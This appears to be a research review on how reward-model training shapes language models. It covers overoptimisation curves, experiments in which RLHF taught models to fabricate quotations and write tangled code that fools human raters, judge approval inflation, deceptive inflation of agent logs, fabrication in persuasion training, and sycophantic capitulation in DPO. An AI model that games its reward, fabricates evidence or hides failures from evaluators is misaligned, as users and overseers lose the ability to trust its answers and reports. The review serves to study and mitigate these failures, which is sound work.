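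None of these experiments trained one assistant on expert labels and another on crowd labels and compared the results. Ivison and colleagues compared 14 preference datasets, but those datasets also differed in their prompts and answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of who labeled them. MultiPref would allow a cleaner test because it has both groups' labels for the same pairs of answers. The test would also need a measure of quality that comes from neither group, since the experts could prefer the assistant trained on their labels just because it matches their tastes.

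## What does training do with an imperfect measure of quality?

Training makes a trait more common if answers with that trait tend to earn higher rewards, whatever the reason. A reward that mostly tracks polish will therefore improve correctness if the model's polished answers are more often right, and reduce it if they are more often wrong. Harder training can undo an early gain because the results depend increasingly on the few answers that the reward model scores highest, and some of those scores are mistakes.

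### How the reward reweights answers

Rafailov and colleagues' result, that the best possible model reweights each answer by exp(r/β), can be written for a single prompt as

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here y is an answer and Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the answers of the starting model, π₀. To see why this is the best, solve the formula for r and put the result into the objective. For any model π, this gives

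E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The term β log Z is the same for every π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

Now take any trait g, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Call w = exp(r/β)/Z the weight of an answer. The average of g after training is the average of g·w over the starting model's answers, and w itself averages 1, so

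change in g = E₀[g·w] − E₀[g] · E₀[w] = Cov₀(g, w)

where the subscript 0 means that the averages are over the starting model's answers. The trait becomes more common if and only if it covaries positively with the weight. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this result and use it to explain why RLHF can make models agree with users' mistakes. Nothing in it requires raters to want the trait, or even to notice it.

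If a share p of the starting model's answers have some yes-or-no trait, training changes that share by p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₀), where w₁ is the average weight of answers with the trait and w₀ is the average weight of answers without it. If the starting model always or never shows the trait, p(1 − p) is zero, so the reward cannot change how often the trait appears.

Real training falls short of this optimum. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) found that PPO and a related algorithm, GRPO, gained much less reward than the formula allows for the same KL divergence. Best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, came close to the limit. The formula therefore predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

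### A worked example

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct and 30% are polished. The reward is 0.1 for correctness plus 1.0 for polish, and β is 0.5. The table shows the results of training from two starting points that differ only in how often the correct answers are also polished.

| Kind of answer | Reward | exp(r/β) | Traits independent: before | After | Polish goes with error: before | After |
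|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, polished | 1.1 | 9.03 | 15% | 41.8% | 10% | 28.5% |
| Correct, plain | 0.1 | 1.22 | 35% | 13.2% | 40% | 15.4% |
| Wrong, polished | 1.0 | 7.39 | 15% | 34.2% | 20% | 46.6% |
| Wrong, plain | 0 | 1.00 | 35% | 10.8% | 30% | 9.5% |

When the traits are independent, correctness rises only from 50% to 55%, while polish rises from 30% to 76%.

At the second starting point, a third of polished answers are correct, compared with 57% of plain ones. Training now lowers correctness to 44% and raises the share of polished answers to 75%, while the average reward more than doubles, from 0.35 to about 0.8. Correctness still raises an answer's reward, but wrong answers have a higher average weight than correct ones because a larger share of them are polished.

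The same reward can also make answers correct much more often. If 20% of answers start out correct and polished and only 10% wrong and polished, with the overall shares of correct and polished answers unchanged, correctness rises to 66%, mostly because of the reward for polish.

Correctness can recover as training gets harder. From the second starting point, it falls to about 43% and then rises, reaching 58% when β is 0.1. By then nearly every answer is polished, so the small bonus for correctness decides between them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists this fall and recovery among four possible patterns that Khalaf and colleagues identified in 2025. The others are steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, and immediate decline.

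A few bad answers with very high scores are enough to make correctness rise and then fall as β decreases. Suppose 50% of answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, 49% are wrong and earn 0, and 1% are wrong but earn 2 because they exploit a flaw in the reward model. Correctness rises to 78% when β is 0.5, then falls to 47% at 0.25 and 25% at 0.2, as the answers that exploit the flaw become more common. The reward model would still do very well in a check on ordinary answers, because it ranks the other 99% perfectly.

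### How raters' bias gets into the reward

When training is light (β is large), the change in a trait is approximately Cov₀(g, r)/β. Whether a yes-or-no trait becomes more or less common then depends only on whether answers with the trait have a higher average reward than answers without it. Shapira and colleagues showed that if a Bradley–Terry reward model fits raters' choices perfectly, this difference in average reward equals the average log-odds that raters prefer an answer with the trait to one without it.

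Because it averages log-odds, a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. Suppose raters choose an answer that agrees with the user's mistake over one that corrects it 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. The average is

0.9 × log(0.55/0.45) + 0.1 × log(0.01/0.99) ≈ −0.28

so the reward favors correction, although raters lean towards agreement in most pairs.

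Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and correction did on the rest. As the covariance result predicts, increasing n in best-of-n sampling made agreement more common in the first group and less common in the second. However, the model was told which kind of answer to write, so its answers may differ from those it would normally give.

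### The overoptimisation curves

The classic measurements of overoptimisation come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human judgments to track quality throughout training would have cost too much, so the OpenAI team replaced the human raters with a model. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold standard" to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Finally, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter assistant against each proxy and recorded its scores from both the proxy and the gold standard.

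The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n sampling: gold = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold = d(a − b·log d)

The constant a describes the initial benefit, and b describes how fast it declines. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), and beyond d = a/b the chosen answers score worse than unselected ones. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and the formula accurately predicted results up to n = 60,000.

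Larger reward models did better. Under reinforcement learning, the coefficient a stayed about the same as the reward model grew and the coefficient b shrank, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More data also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. Collecting four times as many comparisons improved results, but training on the same ones four times did not. A larger assistant gained less because it started from a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

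Random noise in the reward can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Each extra point of proxy score then adds half a point of gold score on average, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model will keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

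Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this loss of accuracy in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They sorted an assistant's answers by whether every token was a plausible continuation given the reward model's training data. The reward model agreed with a gold model, used as the standard, on 75.9% of comparisons when the answers passed this test and 58.1% when they didn't. Guessing would give 50%. The share of answers that failed the test grew during training.

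The gold standard in these experiments is a model of what raters like, so the curves show when predicted approval starts to fall, which isn't necessarily when quality does. If the gold model misses the same errors that raters miss, its score could keep rising while accuracy drops. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out this gap between labels and what people really want. Their proxies also had the same GPT-3 architecture as the gold model and may share some of its errors, which would hide part of the damage done by optimizing against the proxies.

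*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern in training on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an answer should meet. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell to about 28%, while the proxy rose to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak, so the harm from training too long varies a lot between tasks.

### What stopping early or a KL penalty can fix

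In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the assistant had moved from its starting point. A KL penalty made the assistant stop moving sooner but didn't improve the score at any given distance, so it acted like ending training early. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

Stopping early works if quality rises before it falls and developers can tell when it peaks. They can't tell from the training reward, because it keeps rising, so they need some independent measure, even a small one. In Ivison and colleagues' longest PPO run, for example, instruction following began to fall, but this showed only on separate benchmarks. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) proposes scoring a few sample answers with a trusted measure and using the scores to set how strongly to optimise.

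In the worked example where polished answers are more likely to be wrong, stopping training early can't improve correctness. Correctness has already fallen to 47% when β is 1, and weaker training only makes the loss smaller. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) states that a KL penalty limits how much a model changes but not the direction of the change. For example, when Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty in their WebGPT experiment, answers were shorter, but length was still the main source of the gain in reward.

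At the optimum, two answers that earn the same reward keep the relative odds they had before training, whatever the value of β, because their weights are equal. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) shows this for correct solutions and ones that merely fool an automatic checker. The same holds for a sound proof and a plausible fake if a reward model scores them equally.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out in theory when a KL penalty is enough. It splits the reward into true quality plus an error. If the two are independent and extreme values of both are very rare, as in a normal distribution, lowering β keeps raising quality, without limit if quality has no upper bound. If the error has a heavy tail, meaning enormous values are less rare, the penalty can fail completely. A model can give answers with an error of about t in a fraction c/t of cases, which adds about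 c to the average reward. As t grows, such answers become so infrequent that the KL penalty shrinks towards zero and average quality hardly changes.

Two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails. But the favorable result for light tails also requires errors to be independent of quality, and they probably aren't. The team gives an example in which the error averages zero at every level of quality and varies only for middling answers. The highest rewards then go to middling answers with large positive errors, and selecting hard enough for reward returns average quality to where it started.

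A penalty also blocks good changes. Dai and colleagues point out that it holds the assistant near its starting point even where the reward model is reliable. *DAPO* (2025), a reinforcement-learning system for reasoning models, drops the KL penalty because learning to reason at length requires moving far from the starting model. It can do without the penalty because its reward comes from checking the final answer, not from a learned reward model.

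### Improving the reward

Larger sets of comparisons let developers train harder, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the achievable gain that grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training allows. K should therefore grow with log M, because a smaller K wastes data and a larger one invites overoptimisation. By this rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. Experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons fitted the curve closely, although a plain log M fitted almost as well in some of them. A 70-billion-parameter model again took the place of human raters.

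Developers can also collect fresh comparisons as the assistant changes, and train the reward model on the kind of answers it now has to score. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that splitting training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds b·d·log k to the gold score. Going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that later work on repeated rounds also found slower overoptimisation and diminishing gains. The survey also describes overoptimisation in DPO, starting before training has gone through the data once.

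Averaging several reward models removes some errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that with n models the harm shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, provided the models are right on average. But if they all learned from the same raters to overrate long answers, the average will overrate long answers too.

Other methods change how training treats doubtful rewards. Dai and colleagues penalise only answers that stray outside the reward model's training data, and in their tests this limited overoptimisation better than an ordinary KL penalty. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) consider a range of rewards that could plausibly be the true one. They train the assistant to minimise its largest shortfall, across that range, from the best policy for each reward. The assistant's gold score peaked at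 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. A more cautious method, which optimises for the lowest reward in the range, reached only 0.79, so too much distrust of the reward can lower the gold score more than overoptimisation does.

When developers know which trait the reward overrates, they can correct for it directly. Shapira and colleagues show that the smallest change that stops a trait from becoming more common is to subtract

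λ = β log(w₁/w₀)

from the reward of every answer that has it, whenever w₁ is greater than w₀. In the example where polish goes with error, λ is about 0.98. Polish then stays at 30%, and correctness rises to 55% instead of falling to 44%. The researchers derived this correction for agreement with false beliefs but didn't train a model with it. It also requires a detector for the trait, and an assistant trained against a faulty detector could learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

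## Does training teach models to make wrong answers more convincing?

Training can teach models to make wrong answers more convincing, particularly when the judge doesn't check the facts. In the best-known experiment with human raters, training led people to accept many more wrong answers. But in the reading task, the researchers withheld most of the relevant text from the model and all of it from the reward model. When critics supplied the text and used a newer model in one of the three set-ups, training made the model much more accurate.

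### Training for approval on two hard tasks

If raters miss some errors, a model could earn more approval by making its errors harder to spot. Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known answers, so they could tell when a rater had accepted a mistake.

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The researchers kept two choices for each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The programming task used APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

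For reading, the team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 531 answers with arguments. For programming, they fine-tuned Deepseek-Coder-7B on 2,148 sample solutions. They then trained both models with PPO. One reading run used a task-specific reward model fitted to 8,525 human verdicts on answers to reading questions, and the other used a general reward model fitted to 38,716 votes from Chatbot Arena. In programming, the reward was for passing the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study wrote only two or three simple tests per program.

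The raters for the reading task were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They saw the passage next to the model's argument and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The programming raters were ten computer science or electronic engineering students, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts, up to $9 for a program and $3 for a reading question. The team had dropped careless recruits after a practice round. For each task, the raters judged the model's answers to 250 questions from before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written them.

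| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate before and after RLHF | False positive rate before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups. The false positive rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare wrong answers to the same questions.

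In the reading task, raters' error rate rose, and with the task-specific reward model it ended up worse than chance. Greater leniency alone doesn't explain the rise. About half of the answers were right, so accepting more right and wrong answers in equal measure would have left the error rate unchanged.

The error rate rose for most raters, so a few gullible ones can't explain the results either. It rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming. Raters also tried as hard as before, using the full three minutes for each reading question and taking slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). The programming result is statistically the weakest (p = 0.049) because it comes from only ten people.

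### How the wrong answers changed

In the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after training, but more believably after. In one answer about open-access journals, the trained model produced quotations with precise figures for the benefits to national economies. Wen and colleagues classify this evidence as fabricated, but the rater agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as a reason. The model's arguments also became more consistent. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which raters noticed easily.

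Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of the three to five tests that a rater wrote, while those from the earlier model typically failed the first. The trained model also wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, so raters had to rely more on their tests. One of its programs passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clearer structure let the rater find the error.

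The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Avoiding these mistakes is an improvement, but it removes an easy sign that a program is wrong.

A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, did little better than chance at detecting errors in the RLHF-trained programming model's code. In earlier research, a similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a hidden trigger appeared. Perhaps the RLHF-trained model had learned to write programs that pass simple tests without internally representing whether they were correct.

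### A control with a perfect reward

When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models only for choosing the correct answer or passing every test, correctness improved. On 160 questions randomly chosen from the 250, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the imperfect rewards.

In the reading task, the reward didn't depend on the control model's arguments, so they were generally unconvincing, and raters often chose "not sure". In programming, raters became more confident and better calibrated. The control suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't make errors much more convincing unless the reward favours convincing errors. It can't show whether the imperfect rewards were realistic, which is what the critics dispute.

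### What the model and its judge could see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) wanted to build on the experiment but found faults in its code, which they describe in the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* When they repeated the original reading experiment, their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions. Even before RLHF, the fine-tuned model that Wen and colleagues had released chose B 88.5% of the time.

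The cause seemed to be missing text. The code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that the shortened text was insufficient to settle 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. A perfect reader who could answer the other 12% or so, and guessed the rest, would be right

0.12 + 0.88 × 0.5 = 56%

of the time. The original model started at about 52%, so it could hardly become more accurate by reading better. It could still learn to argue better for a guess.

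The reward models scored the answer from the question, the two choices and the model's argument, without the passage, so they couldn't check whether a quotation was real. An appendix table in the original paper lists only these inputs, but the paper doesn't discuss the omission.

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because human evaluators in practice have limited information. Their first author pointed out that human judges in earlier debate experiments hadn't seen the full text either. Chandna and colleagues responded that those judges had other help, such as opposing arguments and a tool that verified quotations.

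The reply is a reasonable defence of using a poorly informed reward model, since real raters often can't read everything. It is a weaker defence of shortening the text given to the model that had to answer, because a developer who wanted correct answers would try to avoid that, and the paper had described its method as a standard RLHF pipeline.

### The rerun

Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward model and gave the whole story to both the answering model and the reward model. Llama 2 couldn't process passages that long, so they used Llama-3.1-8B. They also rewrote the prompts and had the model reason before choosing an answer, rather than choose first and argue afterwards as in the original study.

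Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% with training (the training curve shows a larger rise, from 36% to 70%), whereas in the original it went from about 52% to about 50%. This time, the reward model's scores rose along with accuracy.

In a further run, the critics kept the new model and prompts but brought back the shortened passages and the uninformed reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that access to the full story produced most of the gain. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, even with the same text missing as in the original. This is hard to reconcile with the critics' summary, which attributes the original pattern entirely to the missing text. The new model or the new prompts must also have made a difference, and the critics didn't test them separately.

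The ablation also doesn't show that wrong answers stopped becoming more convincing. The critics defined reward hacking as occurring only when reward rises and accuracy falls. If reward rises while accuracy stays flat, people might still accept more wrong answers, as they did in the original experiment.

The programming task had a milder version of the same problem. About 30% of problem descriptions (35% in the critics' summary) exceeded the model's 384-token limit, and its programs were also limited to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the cap on program length encouraged dense code that people find harder to check. Still, about two-thirds of the descriptions were complete, and the reward came from running the program, which gave some real evidence of correctness, though only from two easy tests.

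### What the rerun leaves open

The critics didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing their model's remaining errors were. If they were as convincing as those in the original experiment, people would have accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% after. Because the model's error rate fell from 51% to 28%, the share of all answers that were both wrong and accepted would still have fallen, from about 24% to about 20%. Users would get more correct answers overall, but would find it harder to catch the wrong ones.

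The critics also didn't rerun the task-specific reading set-up or the programming task, partly because each run took eight high-end processors about three days. The reward model in that reading set-up was never given the passages, so those results are open to the same objection. The programming result is less affected and remains the best evidence from the original study. But the reward in that task was based on tests chosen to imitate raters, not on a model of human preferences. The result therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that training a model to pass a few simple checks can produce programs that also fool people who use similar checks.

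The original raters were misled even though they had the full passage, but ordinary preference training may not produce models that mislead people as much. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and think the risk is plausible for future models. No one appears to have repeated the human experiment with the faults fixed.

The original experiment and the rerun show that the effect of training depends heavily on whether the model and its judge can see the evidence. Training can increase correctness only if correct answers tend to earn higher rewards. When most of the text was missing, the reward could favour persuasive arguments but had almost no connection with correctness. When the text was restored, training made the model more accurate. However, the critics restored it to both the model and the judge, so their rerun can't show what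 happens when the model has the evidence but the judge doesn't, which is closer to the situation of a busy human rater.

### When only the judge lacks the evidence

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses this situation mathematically, using an agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer while the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can earn more approval by hiding failures from the log so that the evaluator overestimates its work, which the paper calls "deceptive inflation". It can also fill the log with detail the evaluator doesn't want, to avoid being underestimated, which the paper calls "overjustification".

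The simulated shop that Liang and colleagues studied fits this description, since only the assistant could see the products' features. RLHF increased the assistant's false claims even when its own data contradicted them, so missing information can't be the only cause of misleading answers.

Other experiments have rewarded models directly for persuasion. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The reward was mainly the change in an AI juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted. When the juror's belief started at 10%, training a 4-billion-parameter model increased the average change from 49 to 86 percentage points. Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six.

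Honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, but the reward didn't distinguish them from fabrication. Some of the fabrication may not have been deliberate, because later versions of the model were worse at recognising invented claims when asked about them directly. Wei and colleagues achieved a better balance between persuasion and honesty by combining a penalty for dishonest tactics with guidance and honest examples.

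*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trade-off with human audiences. Its experiments on political conversations with AI involved nearly 77,000 people in Britain, and the training and prompting methods that increased persuasion also lowered accuracy. In one experiment, a reward model picked the one of at least 12 candidate replies that was most likely to change the person's mind. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive and led them to make more factual claims. Preference training doesn't aim to change people's political views, so the experiments are only an analogy, but they show what can happen when a model is rewarded for being believed rather than for being accurate.

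### When the judge has the evidence but doesn't use it

A judge can err even when it has all the information it needs. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answer grade-school maths problems and judge its own answers without an answer key. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. The judge saw the whole problem and could solve 93% of such problems when it worked them out itself. The answering model had to reply without reasoning at length first, which kept its accuracy low.

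After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 65% to 91%. In a control run that rewarded answers for matching the answer key, training raised accuracy slightly and did not inflate the judge's approval.

The wrong answers also fooled judges that weren't used in training. The false positive rate rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge. The wrong answers that the judge accepted had become shorter on average, so length doesn't explain the increase. When Zhou trained the model to satisfy three judges at once, a fourth judge's false positive rate rose from 56% to 85%.

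The possible damage depends on how often the model is wrong. If a is its accuracy,

pass rate − a = (1 − a) × false positive rate − a × false negative rate

where the false negative rate is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The gap can't exceed 1 − a, because no judge can wrongly accept more answers than are wrong. In the main experiment, the gap reached 0.735 out of a possible 0.79. When the model could reason before answering, it was right 84% of the time at the start, and the gap reached only 0.086. This limits how far the main result applies to strong assistants on easy questions, but developers also train assistants on problems that they often get wrong.

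The inflation wasn't inevitable even on hard problems. With a Gemma model as both answerer and judge, it appeared in three of five runs.

The Qwen judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told to recalculate the answer. But when it had to write down its own answer before considering the one it was judging, it accepted only 1.2%. In a stricter version, used as a training reward, the judge solved the problem without seeing the model's answer. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, though this reward didn't make the answering model more accurate.

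This method needs a judge that can solve the problem. When Zhou used judges to select programs, having them commit to an answer first helped the larger judges but made the smallest one slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The method also needs answers that can be compared exactly, so it doesn't yet work for essays or advice.

Debate may help when the judge can't solve the problem alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) supports this approach, but its judges still made errors. In 14 of 20 test conditions, at least 70% of these errors were accepting wrong answers, which rewards a model for being wrong. The paper recommends that judges treat a critic's objections as evidence to check, since critics also invent faults.

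Human raters could also write down their own answer first, but Zhou tested only AI judges. With three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, many raters would only have time to guess.

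## Does training for approval make assistants agree and flatter?

Training for approval can make assistants agree with users and flatter them, especially when the approval comes from users reacting to answers in their own conversations. Paid annotators favor agreement only slightly, and they usually prefer a well-explained correction to a well-written falsehood. But preference training can make a model give in to users more often even when its data contain no examples of giving in.

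Agreement counts as sycophancy only when it comes at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. Confirming a correct answer is just helpful.

### Annotators and users

Training on user feedback, such as a thumbs-up or a heart, rewards agreement more directly than training on paid annotators' choices. Annotators usually compare two answers to someone else's question, so they have no stake in whether that person was right, and they can be given written guidelines to check facts or reward honest corrections. Users react to answers about their own beliefs, work or problems, with no guidelines and often no way to check what they read. If someone asks whether they were right to stop speaking to their sister, agreement is more pleasant to read than a challenge, and their rating records that reaction.

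Users have one advantage over annotators as judges because they know what they wanted, while annotators often have to guess. But PRISM-X found that training on users' ratings can make a model more sycophantic.

### What raters' choices reward

The best-known early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and all five were sycophantic. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also gave an argument more positive feedback if the user claimed to like it.

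To find out whether human feedback contributed, the team took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and the team fitted the crowd workers' choices with

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A shows more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal, and each α measures how much that feature counts. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices it hadn't been fitted to, about the same share as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features. However, no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance.

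The team then wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, and scored sycophantic answers and corrections with the reward model that had helped train Claude 2. The reward model scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. That comparison is rather unfair, because the correction gave no details and the sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

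Crowd workers also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They couldn't look anything up, and the misconceptions were other people's. The experiment therefore shows how well outside judges resist a persuasive falsehood, and people who already believe it might do worse.

Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's tastes and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the chosen answers repeated fewer mistakes. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

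*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, checked whether raters favor agreement even when the user is wrong. An AI grader scored how agreeable each answer was and judged whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

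| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers, told to choose as if they had written the request | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of the site | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it concerns claims that deserve agreement. This is good evidence that raters don't simply like to see users flattered. In the last column, the Arena's users strongly favored agreement with bad moral claims and the two groups of annotators didn't, which fits the distinction between annotators and users. But the datasets differ in their prompts and answers as well as their raters, and across all claims the crowd workers favored agreement slightly more than the Arena's users did.

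Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on these datasets. Shapira and colleagues showed that optimisation amplifies agreement wherever agreement tends to earn a higher reward, so even a weak preference could have a large effect.

### Agreement from neutral-looking data

Sycophancy can also increase when nobody has rewarded it, as happened with Olmo 3. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* tested the 7-billion-parameter version on 1,000 multiple-choice questions it could answer correctly. After each correct answer, a simulated user objected in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. The rate stayed about the same through the final stage, RLVR.

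The DPO data hardly seem able to teach this. Only 4% of the 260,000 pairs were multi-turn conversations. A user corrected a fact in just 11 pairs, and the assistant did not abandon a right answer in any of them. Taken individually, the examples favor correcting the user. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred answer only 10.6% of the time.

The explanation lies in which models wrote the answers. Almost half were the size-based pairs, which prefer Qwen3 32B's answer to Qwen3 0.6B's. The reward that best accounts for such labels is

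r(y) = log[ p_C(y) / p_R(y) ]

where p_C(y) is the probability that the model behind the preferred answers would write y, and p_R(y) is the same for the model behind the rejected ones. Training on this reward makes the student more like the first model and less like the second, and this can extend to habits that never appear in the data. The larger Qwen model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one.

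The researchers tested this explanation by training 15 more models on answers from different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. With the original Qwen pairs alone, the student gave in 35% of the time. When the researchers labelled the small model's answers as the preferred ones instead, the rate fell to 0.6%. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers without the rejected ones raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most closely linked to the behaviour made little difference, so the effect must be spread thinly across the dataset.

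DPO doesn't always increase sycophancy. Tülu 3's preference pairs used answers from many models, and an AI judge chose between them. Sycophancy fell slightly during the model's DPO stage, but it more than doubled when the researchers replaced those answers with ones from the two Qwen models. Developers could therefore reduce the problem by taking both answers in a pair from models that give in about equally often.

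This test covers only questions that the model first got right, so a model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score. The small Qwen model's result may reflect a tendency to keep any answer more than an ability to tell good objections from bad ones. Still, a user who objects to a correct answer is worse off if the assistant then switches to a wrong one.

The instructions given to AI judges can also introduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a Claude model write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team then trained versions of a small Llama model with criteria that either emphasised one of 20 such values or favoured its opposite. Emphasising the value led to more inappropriate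 agreement than favouring its opposite in all 20 cases, but the average difference was only 3 percentage points (39.9% against 36.9%). The team had picked values likely to have this effect, so the average effect of ordinary criteria is probably smaller.

### Training on hearts

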